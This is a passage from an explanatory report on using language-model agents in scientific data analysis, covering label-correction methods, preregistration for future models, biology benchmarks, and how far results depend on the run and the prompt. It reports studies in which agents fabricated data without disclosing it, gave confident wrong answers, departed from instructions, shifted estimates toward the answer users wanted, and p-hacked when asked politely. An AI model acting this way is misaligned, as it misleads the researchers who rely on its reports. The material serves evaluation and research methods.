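A dishonest researcher could easily have produced a false positive. For 94 percent of the hypotheses with no difference in the human labels, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. The number of attempts explains part of this, since 90 independent tests would give at least one false positive 99 percent of the time. But the share of these hypotheses with a false positive was still 70 percent when Baumann and colleagues allowed only the seven best models. These results support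 Kosch and Feger's warning about PARKing, at least for researchers who do not correct their estimates.

In the 31 percent figure, a comparison counts as an error if its p-value is 0.049 with human labels and 0.051 with model labels, although the two results are practically the same. The models were also much weaker than those available in late 2026, which probably make fewer mistakes. But the researchers removed texts on which human coders disagreed, so the labelling may have been easier than in a typical study. Better models should lower the error rate, but the example of the two parties shows that even 95.5 percent accuracy can be too low if most errors fall on one side.

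### Whether the corrections are worth using

Baumann and colleagues also tested 21 ways of using between 25 and 1,000 human labels to reduce these errors. Simply replacing the model's labels with human ones where they existed helped little, leaving false positives at 30 to 38 percent. Design-based supervised learning reduced them substantially. In a related method, confidence-driven inference, experts label more of the texts that the model is likely to get wrong. This brought false positives down to the intended 5 percent with as few as 100 human labels.

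Correction also greatly increased the share of real differences that were missed, by up to 60 percentage points compared with the uncorrected mixture. Some of this was unavoidable, because a hundred expert labels contain too little information to reveal a small difference, and the corrected interval reflects that. Uncorrected labels reveal more real differences partly because they produce significant results more often, even when no difference exists.

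More surprisingly, researchers did best, on average, by ignoring the models and using 1,000 human labels alone, with an overall error rate of about 20 percent. This seems to conflict with the theory, in which a well-tuned correction should do at least as well as the expert labels alone.

*Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates* (Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues, 2025) reported more favorable results for the corrections. It tested prediction-powered inference and design-based supervised learning on four datasets, with labels from four models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek v3. For each setting, the researchers drew 250 samples and measured how far the estimated coefficients were from those based on expert labels for every text. On average, both corrections produced closer estimates than the expert labels in the sample alone.

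Design-based supervised learning usually clearly outperformed prediction-powered inference. But on a dataset about misinformation, it did worse than both prediction-powered inference and expert labels alone at every sample size. Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues could not explain why. They suspect that the weights in its formula make it unstable, which is plausible given how far a score like −15.2 is from the others. They started at 200 expert labels because both methods became unreliable with fewer.

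The two studies may disagree largely because they measured different things. Baumann and colleagues checked whether each result fell on the correct side of the 0.05 significance threshold, while Audinet de Pieuchon and colleagues measured how far estimates were from the right answer. An estimate can move closer to the right answer without crossing the threshold. The studies also used different datasets and had only one correction method in common. Together they give good reason not to publish uncorrected labels, but weaker reason to expect corrected estimates to be much better than those from expert labels alone. A researcher with fewer than 200 expert labels should probably collect more before relying on either method. With several hundred, she can calculate both the corrected and the expert-only estimate, but she should decide beforehand which to report.

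### Preregistering for a model that does not exist yet

Researchers disagree about whether a correction also prevents prompt-hacking. Ludwig and colleagues argue that it largely does, because all corrected estimates are of the same quantity, whichever prompt produced them. In *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, Thomas, Gligorić and Shah (2026) reply that these corrections do not safeguard against p-hacking.

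Correcting a model's labels against a sample labeled by experts exposes the bias of a prompt that mislabels one party's speeches, so a researcher can no longer benefit from it. But each corrected estimate still contains random error, which she can exploit by trying many prompts and reporting only the smallest p-value.

Ordinary preregistration works best when the data do not exist yet, because a scientist who commits to an analysis before her experiment cannot adjust it to the results. If she uses an existing language model, however, she can secretly try many prompts before registering one. Thomas and colleagues therefore propose that she develop her method on current models, register it, and run the final analysis on the first suitable model released afterwards. The registration must include the prompts, the settings, the statistical test and a precise rule for which future models qualify.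 For example, she might name four companies and require a minimum benchmark score. She should also state what she will do if the new model gives too many unusable answers.

They tested the idea on two questions with known answers. One was what share of 100 peer reviews from 2020 were written by AI, which they took to be zero because the reviews predate public chatbots. The other was how often the second day was lower in calories in pairs of consecutive days from 100 people's food diaries, which should be about half the time. They tried 11 combinations of prompt and settings on 20 models. A combination counted as a successful hack if it labelled at least 3 percent of the reviews as AI-written, or picked the second day as lower in calories at least 53 percent of the time.

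A hack that worked on one model failed on the next in 17 of 23 cases for the reviews and 32 of 44 for the diaries, or about 73 percent of the time in both. Thomas and colleagues also followed their own advice by registering the test in March 2026 and waiting for an eligible model. The first, xAI's Grok 4.20, came out six days later, and only one of the seven hacks that had worked on the previous model worked on Grok. Someone who registered on a random day during their study period would have waited a median of about ten days for an eligible model.

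These numbers probably overstate the protection against serious manipulation. Thomas and colleagues calculate that with only 100 diaries, a researcher would need a rate of 59 percent for a statistically significant result. Only two of the 44 diary hacks reached that rate, and many of the others were small deviations that could easily disappear by chance on a new attempt. The basic idea does not depend on these figures, though, because nobody can test prompts on a model that does not exist yet. A researcher could still register several plans and report only the one that succeeds, but all preregistration has this weakness.

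Waiting for a new model does not correct bias. If the new model also misclassifies quoted insults as hostility, the false gap between the parties will return even if the study is preregistered. A researcher could combine the two safeguards by registering her prompt and correction method, having experts label a random sample, and then running the new model on both the sample and the rest of the data. The expert labels remain usable because they do not depend on the model.

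### Where the correction fails

All these methods treat the expert labels as the truth. The corrected estimate shows what the experts would have found if they had read every text, with a margin of error because they read only some. If the experts see hostility too often in one party's speeches and create a false gap of 4 points, the correction will reproduce that gap, and the confidence interval will not account for the error. Egami and colleagues acknowledge that accurate expert labels may be impossible to obtain in some settings. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) addresses this problem. Having several experts label the same speeches independently helps reveal careless mistakes, but not a prejudice they share.

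The experts' sample can also fail to represent the rest of the collection. If experts label the 500 best-known speeches because the transcripts are easy to find, they learn only how the model handles famous speeches. The same problem arises when a researcher applies last year's correction to this year's speeches, or when a company updates its model after it has processed the experts' sample. Egami and colleagues designed their method for collections that are complete from the start, so it suits a historical archive much better than a continuous stream of social media posts.

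A correction repairs averages and regression coefficients but does not change the individual labels. A hospital could use one to estimate how many of its 100,000 patients have notes that mention a fall at home, but it still would not know which labels are wrong, so it could not use the corrected total to decide which patients to visit.

The method also needs many similar cases with known answers, which open-ended analysis lacks. Experts can label 500 speeches, but nobody has a random sample of 500 studies like the hospital's, each with an agreed correct analysis, to use in calculating an agent's average error. A researcher can use the method to correct machine-made labels that an agent uses along the way, but not to correct the agent's decision to leave out patients who stayed more than 30 days.

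## Does accuracy on tests carry over to new data?

The closest substitute for such a sample is a benchmark, a collection of tasks with known answers that developers use to score their agents. To rely on an opaque agent because it tested well, researchers need its score to predict how often it will be right on new data. Critics reply that a high score is evidence only about the benchmark's tasks and similar ones, and that a laboratory's next dataset may differ in ways nobody has noticed. Errors that produce no warning matter most here, because a researcher will notice an analysis that crashes.

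### How a benchmark works

Test builders choose a dataset, write a question about it and record the answer they will accept. An agent receives the question and the files in an isolated workspace, writes and runs code, and submits an answer. A program, or sometimes another language model, compares that answer with the accepted one. The score is usually an average over all tasks and several attempts at each.

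In *GeneBench*, Li and Ho (2026) describe a typical task from a benchmark they built at OpenAI. Using data from a study that invited 520 people, the agent has to find which of 60 genetic variants is most strongly associated with LDL cholesterol. It also has to estimate how much each copy of that variant changes LDL cholesterol in people who take no medication. Some participants take statins, which lower their measured cholesterol. People with high cholesterol were more likely to come for the blood test, and two of the variants have technical faults.

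The agent should use earlier, untreated measurements from 100 participants to estimate what the others' cholesterol would be without statins. It should then give more weight to participants who resemble those who did not attend, and drop the faulty variants. The accepted answer is variant 42, with an effect of 9.96 milligrams per decilitre. An agent that corrects for statins but not for attendance gets no credit.

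### What can make a score misleading

A model may have seen a benchmark's answers in training, especially if the benchmark reuses published studies. Li and Ho avoid this by simulating the data for their benchmark. *GeneBench-Pro* (Li and Ho, 2026) presents a harder version with 129 problems. They released ten, gave 50 to the testing company Artificial Analysis and kept the rest private.

Benchmark tasks may also be tidier than real ones. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* warns that tests built on images chosen for scientific papers can miss the failed experiments and ambiguous images of ordinary laboratory work. Li and Ho acknowledge that their original benchmark, which uses simulated data, does not try to reproduce the missing documentation and odd irregularities of real studies. They also design each problem so that the data support only one defensible answer,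 which is often not true of real data.

When several answers are defensible, grading against only one of them can make a good agent look bad. Suppose an analysis has three steps, and at each step a competent agent has a 30 percent chance of making a reasonable choice that the benchmark's builders did not consider. If any such choice changes the result, the agent will match the accepted answer only 0.7³, or about 34 percent, of the time, even if it makes no mistakes. Li and Ho argue that many biology benchmarks based on historical data have this problem, which makes their longer tasks look harder than they are.

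The accepted answer can also be wrong. Outside experts reviewed 84 candidate problems for GeneBench-Pro, and Li and Ho withdrew two because of fatal flaws. In another problem, the builders' solution incorrectly implemented a standard method for estimating genetic correlations, so an agent that used the method correctly could have failed. Li and Ho corrected that solution, but 47 of the final 129 problems had no outside review.

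### The scores in biology

*Announcing BixBench* (Rodriques, Mitchener and colleagues, March 2025) introduced a test of agents on bioinformatics, the computational analysis of biological data. The best score was about 17 percent. By spring 2026, Mirror Physics had reported in *Benchmarking Scientific Intelligence* that its agent Axon scored 92 percent on BixBench-Verified-50, a checked subset of 50 questions. The scores are not directly comparable, because the later one covers only selected questions, but they leave little doubt that agents had improved greatly at such tasks.

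Those tasks were short. Koch (2026) says in *BixBench3* that most existing scientific benchmarks consist of analyses that would take a person about an hour. BixBench3 has 20 tasks, each on the scale of a whole published study. The agent receives the raw data, a research objective and a general plan, and has to produce files such as a table of genes that are more active in one group than another. A program compares these files, 138 across all the tasks, with those from the original studies. According to Edison Scientific's *BixBench3* (2026), Google's Gemini 4 Argon had the best score in October 2026, at 0.523 out of 1. Edison Scientific also reports that an average attempt took 6.8 hours and cost $43 in the first round of tests, which included 13 models.

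A score of 0.523 is an average of how well the files matched, so an agent can get it by doing part of every study correctly, without getting half of the studies fully right. Some of the shortfall may come from defensible choices that differed from the original researchers'.

The builders of BioMysteryBench remove the labels from real biological data and ask an agent to work out, for example, which human organ some cells came from or which gene an experimenter switched off. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (2026) explains that the answers come from how the samples were made or from separate laboratory tests, so they do not depend on one scientist's interpretation. Whoever wrote a question also had to submit an analysis showing that the data contain the answer. Up to five experts tried each of the 99 questions, and at least one expert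 solved 76 of them.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 ranked first on Vals AI's *BioMysteryBench* (2026), with 81.11 percent, as of November 5, 2026. The published error counts imply 270 attempts per model, so Sonnet 5.5 got about 219 right and the next four models got 214 or 215. That difference is too small for a laboratory to base its choice on. Vals AI counts a refusal as a failure, and some models have filters that block biology questions, so a low score does not always mean poor analysis.

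A model can do well on one of these benchmarks and badly on another. The GeneBench-Pro figure below comes from OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, and the other two come from the public leaderboards.

| Benchmark | What earns credit | GPT-6 Astra's score |
|---|---|---|
| BioMysteryBench | Identifying a hidden fact about the data | 79.3% |
| BixBench3 | Matching the files from a published study, with partial credit | 0.492 |
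| GeneBench-Pro | Getting the final estimate right, with no partial credit | 37.1% |

The results are compatible because the tasks require different things. An agent identifying which organ some cells came from can check whether several sets of genes point to the same organ. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 4.6 often did this when it was unsure. But in the cholesterol problem, an effect of 7 looks as plausible as one of 9.96, and the agent has to make every important decision correctly.

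GeneBench-Pro problems contain between 3 and 13 such decisions, with a median of 6. If an agent had an independent 85 percent chance of getting each one right, it would solve about 61 percent of problems with three decisions, 38 percent with six and 12 percent with thirteen. Real decisions vary in difficulty, but Li and Ho found that pass rates on the original GeneBench fell as the number of decisions rose.

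Their review of the agents' written reasoning suggests why. In most failures, the agent noticed the warning sign but did not change the analysis enough. In one problem, GPT-5.4 found that a variant's effect had the wrong sign and corrected it for an intermediate step, but then reported the uncorrected sign in its answer. GPT-5.5 kept the correction in its answer.

Models have improved quickly on these problems. OpenAI's *Introducing GeneBench-Pro* (2026) reported in June that GPT-5.6 Sol solved 28.7 percent, or 31.5 percent in a more intensive mode, and predicted that models might reach the benchmark's ceiling by the end of the year. GPT-6 Astra's 37.1 percent was still well below that ceiling. Scores depend heavily on which problems the builders include. GPT-5.5 solved 25.0 percent of the original GeneBench but only 12.0 percent of GeneBench-Pro, for which Li and Ho redesigned 54 problems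 and added 29.

### Wins that do not recur

An average score can hide whether a model has a dependable method or sometimes gets lucky. Anthropic gave each model five attempts at every BioMysteryBench question. Claude Opus 4.6 was consistent on the questions that at least one expert had solved. Of those it ever got right, it got 86 percent right in at least four of the five attempts, and only 9 percent in just one or two.

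On the 23 questions that no expert had solved, the share of Opus's successes that were brittle rose to 44 percent. For the weaker Claude Sonnet 4.6, the share rose from 9 to 56 percent. These percentages are consistent with each model solving only nine questions, with four brittle successes for Opus and five for Sonnet, so the exact values mean little. But Anthropic saw the same pattern in its later models.

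If an agent finds the right answer in one attempt out of five, a researcher who runs it once will probably get a wrong answer. One who runs it five times may not recognise the right answer, because laboratories use agents most ambitiously on questions their own staff cannot answer. The wording of the answers won't help much in telling right from wrong. Vals AI had another language model classify the final messages of failed attempts, and found that agents overwhelmingly gave a confident wrong answer instead of admitting uncertainty, though OpenAI's models admitted it more often than others.

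### A clinical analysis, stage by stage

Three studies published in 2026 examined how agents behave during longer scientific tasks. *Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* (2026), in the *Journal of Medical Internet Research*, tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 on records of 118,255 clinic visits by patients with a retinal disease. Researchers had already published an analysis of these data with their code, which served as the reference. The agent worked in three versions of the Claude software. It proposed research questions in nine runs, wrote and carried out its own analysis plan in another nine, and carried out the researchers' detailed plan in the last nine.

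| Stage | Result |
|---|---|
| Research questions | 18 questions, with average ratings out of 5 of 4.2 for importance, 3.5 for feasibility and 3.0 for novelty |
| Analysis plan | All 9 plans chose suitable statistical methods |
| Selecting the cases | With its own plan, the agent left out 184 eyes in 7 of 9 runs; with the researchers' plan, it matched the reference in 7 of 8 completed runs |
| Statistical code | Median times were almost identical in all 17 completed runs, but several regression formulas were wrong |
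| Written summary | 8 of 17 satisfactory, 7 with a minor problem, 2 with serious ones |

The agent left out 184 eyes because it wrote a strict inequality, such as `<`, where the reference used a non-strict one, such as `<=`. It analyzed 5,794 eyes instead of 5,978, and the code ran without a warning. This error barely changed the main estimates, but a similar mistake that excluded sicker patients could have changed them a lot.

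The errors in the formulas distorted the results more. In their plan, the researchers instructed the agent to leave the number of injections out of a regression and explained why, but the agent often included it anyway. In the reference analysis, patients who started with slightly better eyesight (five more letters on an eye chart) reached good eyesight at a 43 percent higher rate. This figure was between 22 and 26 percent in four of the eight completed runs and close to the reference in the other four.

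A good plan did not guarantee good code. One of the two best plans led to a script that crashed. The other correctly excluded the injections, but the agent's code included them. In the worst run, the agent reversed the direction of an effect, then called the result a paradox and explained it confidently.

The study also found evidence of leakage. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4.6 about the published paper without providing any files, it gave the correct number of eyes and the correct effect, but its analyses got both wrong. The leaked answers did not lead to correct code, although they may have helped the model choose suitable methods.

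The reference analysis was itself flawed, because its regression broke one of the method's assumptions and ignored the fact that some records came from the same patient. None of the agent's original runs tested the assumption, and an agent that had fixed the problem might have scored lower for departing from the published numbers. When the researchers later asked explicitly for such tests, the agent performed them in 17 of 18 runs.

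Sonnet 4.6 scores only 0.153 on BixBench3, less than a third of the best score. Anthropic has since replaced it with stronger models, so current agents probably make fewer of these mistakes. Better models will still make some errors about which patients belong in a group, because if a plan doesn't say whether to include a patient who falls exactly on the limit, the agent has to ask or guess.

### Silent failures in astrophysics

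In *Plausible but Wrong*, Rawat and Flek (2026) tested CMBAgent, an open-source agent system for astrophysics. In 14 shorter tasks, it ran on GPT-4o-mini and had to use a standard program for calculating properties of the early universe. It scored an average of 0.85 out of 1 with access to the program's manual and 0.15 without it. In about 47 percent of the attempts without the manual, it produced a complete but inaccurate result. In one task, it usually omitted a setting even with the manual, which made the output wrong by a factor of about 100,000.

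The other four tasks were closer to research. In one, the agent had to estimate the mass of the dark matter around a galaxy from how fast the galaxy rotates. Its five answers differed by a factor of about 800, and none was close to the published value. In one attempt, the agent mentioned that the data left the answer uncertain, but it never warned that its estimates were physically implausible.

In another task, the agent correctly estimated the share of dark energy in the universe from observations of exploding stars in all four attempts that finished. It also reported a value for the universe's expansion rate, which these data cannot determine without further information, so its answer only reflected the range of values it had assumed at the start. The prompt asked for both quantities, although Rawat and Flek count the expansion rate as an unauthorised addition. It would be fairer to criticise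 the agent for not warning them that it could not estimate the expansion rate from these data.

GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024 and many later models have surpassed it, so these error rates are weak evidence of how a current agent would perform. The effect of the manual is more likely to persist in newer models. A benchmark score measures a model together with its tools and documents, so a laboratory that uses the same model with its own poorly documented software may get much worse results.

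### Agents that disregard their own evidence

An agent can also reach a wrong conclusion after collecting evidence against it. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*, Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) ran agents more than 25,000 times on tasks in eight areas, mostly in chemistry and materials science. Some tasks had a clear procedure, such as running a molecular simulation. Others required the agent to form and test hypotheses, such as which ions were in a solution. The agents used GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 or the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B.

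The researchers then classified each step in a sample of the agents' records as a hypothesis, a test, evidence and so on, and traced how the steps were connected. In 68 percent of the records, the agent obtained a result and carried on without using it. In 53 percent, it stated a hypothesis without testing it, and it changed its position because of contrary evidence in only 26 percent. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* reports that the sample contained 619 records and that a record counted toward the 68 percent if the agent ignored evidence even once.

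That threshold makes the figure less alarming than it sounds. Agents ignored evidence most often on tasks with a clear procedure, which they also solved most reliably. They did so in 82 percent of records on those tasks and 60 percent on tasks that required hypotheses. Some of the unused results were probably unimportant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the classifying, although it was also one of the models tested.

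Agents rarely changed their conclusions, which is more worrying for open-ended research, where the first hypothesis is often wrong. On the two hardest kinds of task, an agent had less than a 5 percent chance of succeeding every time in four to six attempts.

All three models are now out of date, and newer reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in steps before answering, may handle evidence better. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tested whether models revise probabilities correctly as new data arrive. Models broke the rules of probability when they answered without reasoning, but modern reasoning models calculated the exact answer when the problem had a single correct one, and they stayed consistent over more than ten pieces of data. This is good evidence that current models can update a belief when someone asks them to. In a long analysis, an agent also has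 to notice that a strange result bears on its hypothesis, and the failures in GeneBench show that an agent can notice this and still fail.

### What a laboratory can learn from a score

A public score is most useful for ruling models out. A laboratory that wants an agent to carry out whole studies has little reason to use one that scores 0.15 on BixBench3 when others score 0.5. A high score justifies a closer look, but it doesn't give the error rate on the laboratory's own work, because the benchmark's tasks are not a random sample of that work. A model that scores 81 percent on BioMysteryBench could be right more often than that on a hospital's analyses if the questions are routine, or much less often if the hospital's records are badly documented.

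The hospital can get a better estimate of the agent's accuracy by testing it on analyses the hospital has already done. It might collect 30 finished analyses, preferably unpublished, whose results two statisticians have confirmed. For each, the statisticians would write down which patients belong in the analysis, which formulas are acceptable and what range of estimates is defensible. The agent would then receive the original, uncleaned files and the instructions staff would normally give.

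*Performance, Failures, and Oversight of a Large Language Model Agent* recommends scoring each stage separately, so that a good plan doesn't hide bad code, and checking the formula in the code against the plan. It also suggests varying how much guidance the agent gets. In the retina study, more detailed instructions solved most of the problems with selecting cases but not those with the formulas.

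The hospital should also test the agent under changed conditions. *BioAgent Bench* (2026) does this by altering the input files and tools and checking whether an agent's results remain sound. In the study of phone calls after discharge, a tester could swap the codes for answered and unanswered calls in both the data and the codebook. An agent that reads the codebook should still reach the same conclusion.

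A few of the tasks should be impossible, and the agent needs a way to report this. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) reports that the share of runs with undisclosed made-up data fell to 3.2 percent when agents could declare a failure. Made-up data still appeared in 55.6 percent of runs, so agents disclosed it in most cases, but a hurried reader could miss the disclosure.

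With thirty analyses, the hospital can detect an agent that often makes serious errors, but it cannot confirm that an agent rarely makes them. If the agent made no serious error in any of the thirty, its true error rate could still be as high as about 10 percent, with 95 percent confidence. To lower that limit to 1 percent, the hospital would need about 300 analyses without a serious error. Running the same analysis ten times does not count as ten tests, because an agent may repeat its mistake, as Sonnet 4.6 did with the missing eyes. The hospital could add simulated datasets, but they contain only the problems that somebody thought to include. It would also have to repeat at least part of the test whenever it changed the model.

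### What evidence would settle the question

The most convincing evidence would come from a data-analysis contest modeled on CASP, which established AlphaFold2's accuracy. Laboratories in many fields would give agents new datasets before anyone knew the results, and seal the agents' answers. They would later compare the sealed answers with repeated experiments, larger samples or other findings that did not depend on the agents. Human analysts would work on the same data, because neither the clinical nor the astrophysics study measured how often people make the same mistakes.

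The organisers would record each agent's benchmark scores in advance and check whether higher scores predicted fewer silent errors. If they did so consistently, including in fields the benchmarks do not cover, researchers would have good reason to rely on public tests. If silent errors remained common among the highest-scoring agents, or depended mainly on the field and the state of the data, each laboratory would have to rely on its own tests.

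## How much do results depend on the run, the prompt and the user?

Human analysts often reach different results from the same data, so an agent's consistency should be compared with theirs. The usual baseline is *Observing many researchers using the same data and hypothesis…* (Breznau, Rinke and colleagues, 2022), in which 73 teams tested whether immigration reduces support for social policy. In a random sample of 20 of those teams drawn by Alizadeh and colleagues, about 22 percent of estimates were significantly negative, 19 percent were significantly positive, and the rest were compatible with no effect. Only 8 of 72 teams concluded that the data supported the hypothesis.

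Other projects have produced similar disagreement. In one, 29 teams tested whether football referees give more red cards to dark-skinned players, and 20 found a significant effect. In a 2026 project, independent researchers reanalyzed the data behind 100 published papers, and 34 percent of the reanalyses gave the same result as the original. Different results can still support the same conclusion, but a reader who sees only one analysis can't tell how much its result depended on the analyst.

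### Variation when nobody asks for a particular result

Many language models have a temperature setting, which users can lower to zero to remove the randomness from word choice. In *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes*, Cui and Alexander (2026) tested whether this makes an analysis repeatable. They gave six models 12 years of public appointment records from New Brunswick, Canada. Each model had to write code that combined the yearly files, found people who returned to the same post, calculated each department's reappointment rate, and regressed that rate on the number of appointments. The researchers varied the temperature and how they gave the instructions, and had each model make ten attempts with each combination, for a total of 480.

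The models often produced different estimates under identical settings, even at temperature zero. They handled the regression fairly consistently and diverged mostly in preparing the data, where they made different choices about how to order tied records, what to do with missing department names and which files to include. Most attempts still found no significant relationship, as a human analyst had, but a few could have led to the opposite conclusion. The models wrote their code without seeing any intermediate results, so agents that can inspect the data as they work might do better or worse.

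In *Nonstandard Errors in AI Agents*, Gao and Xiao (2026) gave 150 copies of Claude Code ten years of trading data on a fund that follows the S&P 500 share index and asked each copy to test six hypotheses. One hypothesis concerned the quoted spread (the gap between the best buying and selling prices), which the instructions defined. All 150 agents found that the spread had narrowed, and the middle half of their estimates lay between 6.2 and 6.6 percent a year.

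The instructions did not define trading volume, and the agents measured it in two ways. The 90 that measured it in dollars found that it grew by about 6 percent a year, while the 60 that counted shares found that it fell by nearly 5 percent. Agents within each group agreed closely. Both groups were right, because the fund's price roughly doubled over the decade and investors were trading fewer shares for more money. A researcher could have prevented the disagreement by specifying dollar volume in the prompt.

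The agents' choice of method also depended on the model. To judge how efficiently the market set prices, 87 of the 100 agents running on Claude Sonnet 4.6 measured whether one price change helps to predict the next. All 50 agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 instead compared how much prices vary over longer and shorter intervals. A laboratory that always uses the same model could get very consistent results that depend on the method that model usually chooses.

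All 150 agents, across both models, measured change by fitting a linear trend. Gao and Xiao had copied their design from a project in which 164 human teams analyzed a futures market. Only 35 percent of those teams fitted a linear trend, while 58 percent calculated the change from one period to the next. The agents were asked for an average yearly change, which may have encouraged them all to fit a trend.

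Agents sometimes try as many methods as people, or more. In the immigration study, Codex used about as wide a range of methods as the human teams, and Claude Code estimated an average of 53 statistical models per run, compared with 16 for the sampled human teams. With neutral instructions, 2 of Claude Code's 20 runs and 3 of Codex's 20 supported the hypothesis, close to the human rate of 8 in 72.

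### When the user wants a particular answer

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, studied what happens when instructions favour one conclusion. They gave three datasets, including the one on red cards, to agents running on four models, and specified which quantity to estimate. The instructions came in five versions: one was neutral, one called the hypothesis implausible, one called it plausible, one told the agent to search for analyses that supported it, and the most aggressive openly encouraged p-hacking.

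Runs under the most aggressive version supported the hypothesis 34 to 66 percentage points more often than runs under the sceptical version, depending on the dataset. Calling the hypothesis plausible or implausible made only a modest difference. An AI auditor read the full record of all 4,946 runs and judged 67 percent valid. It rejected 21 to 23 percent of the runs under the three milder versions and more than half under the other two. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the gap between the most aggressive and sceptical versions but did not close it.

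In *Do Claude Code and Codex P-Hack?*, Asher, Malzahn and colleagues (2026) ran 640 agent sessions on null results, where the original researchers had found no clear effect. The agents refused blunt requests to p-hack but complied when the request presented the same kind of search as legitimate research. Such refusals give little protection against a determined user, and none against a researcher who sincerely believes her search is good practice.

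Alizadeh and colleagues separated the effect of a belief from that of an instruction. In one version of their experiment, they began the prompt by telling the agent that it believed immigration strongly reduces support for social policy. In another, they told the agent to explore defensible alternatives and select the results that best fitted the hypothesis.

| Prompt | Claude Code runs supporting the hypothesis | Codex runs supporting the hypothesis |
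|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| States a belief | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Asks for supporting results | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

The stated belief had no detectable effect on the estimates or the verdicts. The instruction to select supporting results reversed most of Claude Code's verdicts, although its estimates changed little. The share of estimates that were significantly negative rose from 19 to 26 percent, which could be chance. With neutral instructions, Claude Code cited a rule it had set in advance for reaching a verdict in 10 of its 20 conclusions, such as requiring four of six results to be negative and significant. When told to select supporting results, it cited one in only 2.

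Claude Code was partly following its prompt, which called for results that fitted. A reader may see the verdict without the prompt and be misled. A researcher can reduce this risk by writing the rule for the verdict herself before the agent starts, then applying it to all the estimates.

Milder wording can also change the results. Allen and Peterson (2026), in *Intelligence Without Integrity*, simulated hospital price data from before and after a merger, so they knew the right answer. Prices rose by 7 to 10 percent in three departments and did not change in three others. They asked 14 models to determine whether prices had risen, to show that prices had risen, or to show that prices had not risen. The strongest models gave estimates closer to zero when asked to show that prices had not risen. The models that were most accurate with neutral wording, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, tended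 to shift their estimates the most.

Allen and Peterson suggest that the same sophistication that helps a model analyze data well also helps it detect what the user wants. This is plausible, but their measure probably exaggerates the pattern, because it divides the change in a model's estimate by its neutral estimate. A drop of one percentage point counts as a 50 percent shift for an accurate model that starts at 2 percent, but only a 5 percent shift for a poor model that starts at 20 percent. They also counted a conclusion of "no effect" as zero when averaging estimates, so some of the apparent change in estimates may come from models changing their verdict on whether there is an effect.

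### Opposed beliefs and a hundred analyses

*The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (Miao, Pritchard and Zou, 2026) provides the strongest evidence that beliefs can steer an agent. It compares agents with 42 of the human teams from the immigration study whose members had clear views for or against immigration. Each team had estimated how much support for welfare changes when immigrants' share of the population rises by one percentage point. In a reanalysis by George Borjas and Nate Breznau, the pro-immigration teams' estimates averaged 2.8 percentage points higher than the anti-immigration teams' estimates.

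Miao and colleagues gave each agent one of the two beliefs and told all of them to analyze the data rigorously. The average gap between the two groups of agents was 2.0 points, or 72 percent of the human gap. Agents with opposed beliefs also got different results on coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight.

Each agent ran ten analyses in each of ten rounds, then chose one of the 100 to report. In the first round, agents with opposed beliefs got nearly the same results. Their results diverged as they decided what to try next, and diverged further when they chose which analysis to report. For example, two agents found similar small negative associations between immigration and support for welfare, and each responded in a way that a competent researcher could defend. The anti-immigration agent took the association as evidence that immigration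 reduces support. The pro-immigration agent suggested that other differences between countries were responsible and planned to control for them.

Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures among countries and survey years so that there was no real relationship to find. A gap of 0.8 points remained, compared with 2.0 points in the real data. Selection alone can therefore create some disagreement, but patterns in real data seem to give agents more to choose from.

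A different AI model found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160 reports (86 percent). Human reviewers with PhD-level statistical training examined 40 of the reports, three reviewers to each, and at least two of the three passed 31 of them (78 percent). They read a summary of the chosen analysis but did not see the other 99 analyses. An acceptable analysis can still be misleading if the agent chose it because of its result.

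### Why the findings conflict

Miao and colleagues found that beliefs had a large effect, Bertran and colleagues found a modest one, and Alizadeh and colleagues detected none. The prompts explain some of this difference. Alizadeh and colleagues stated the belief in an opening sentence. Miao and colleagues applied stronger pressure than a belief alone, using a full paragraph that also told the agent to trust its own judgement about which findings were most credible, and reminding it of its perspective at the start of every round.

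The two studies also measured different things. Miao and colleagues looked at the one analysis each agent chose to report, while Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the estimates in a run, which hides any bias in choosing among them. Alizadeh and colleagues compared one belief with none, whereas Miao and colleagues compared two opposed beliefs, which would double the difference if each belief shifted the estimates by the same amount in its own direction. With only 20 runs for each prompt, Alizadeh and colleagues could easily have missed a moderate effect.

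Bertran and colleagues gave their agents less freedom by fixing the quantity to estimate. This cannot fully explain the difference in results, because Miao and colleagues still found a gap when they fixed the outcome and the measure of immigration. The studies also used different models. On present evidence, a passing mention of what the user expects is a small risk. The risk is larger when an agent tries many analyses, is repeatedly reminded of the preferred answer, and then decides which result to report.

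### Reporting many runs

Cui and Alexander advise researchers to run an analysis many times, use models from at least two companies, and consider the whole distribution of results. If one run in ten would reverse the conclusion, ten independent runs have a 65 percent chance of including at least one reversal, and it takes 29 runs to raise that chance to 95 percent. The researcher should fix the number of runs in advance and report them all, because otherwise each extra run is another chance to find a result she likes. Bertran and colleagues also want researchers to publish their exact prompts along with their code and data.

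An average of the runs can be meaningless. Averaging the estimates for the index fund would put annual growth in trading volume at about 1.8 percent, which is wrong whether volume is measured in dollars or in shares. A specification curve is more informative because it charts the estimates from lowest to highest and marks the choices behind each one. A reader could see that nearly all the negative estimates came from counting shares, and the researcher can then explain which definition fits her question.

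Repeated runs can also test how much a published analysis depends on choices it didn't document. Bertran and colleagues gave agents the documented method of one human team from the red-card study and let them make any decisions it left open. The agents' estimates clustered around the team's, so the undocumented choices had mattered little. If the estimates had varied widely, the researchers could have looked for the choices that caused the variation and specified them in future studies.

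### The m-value

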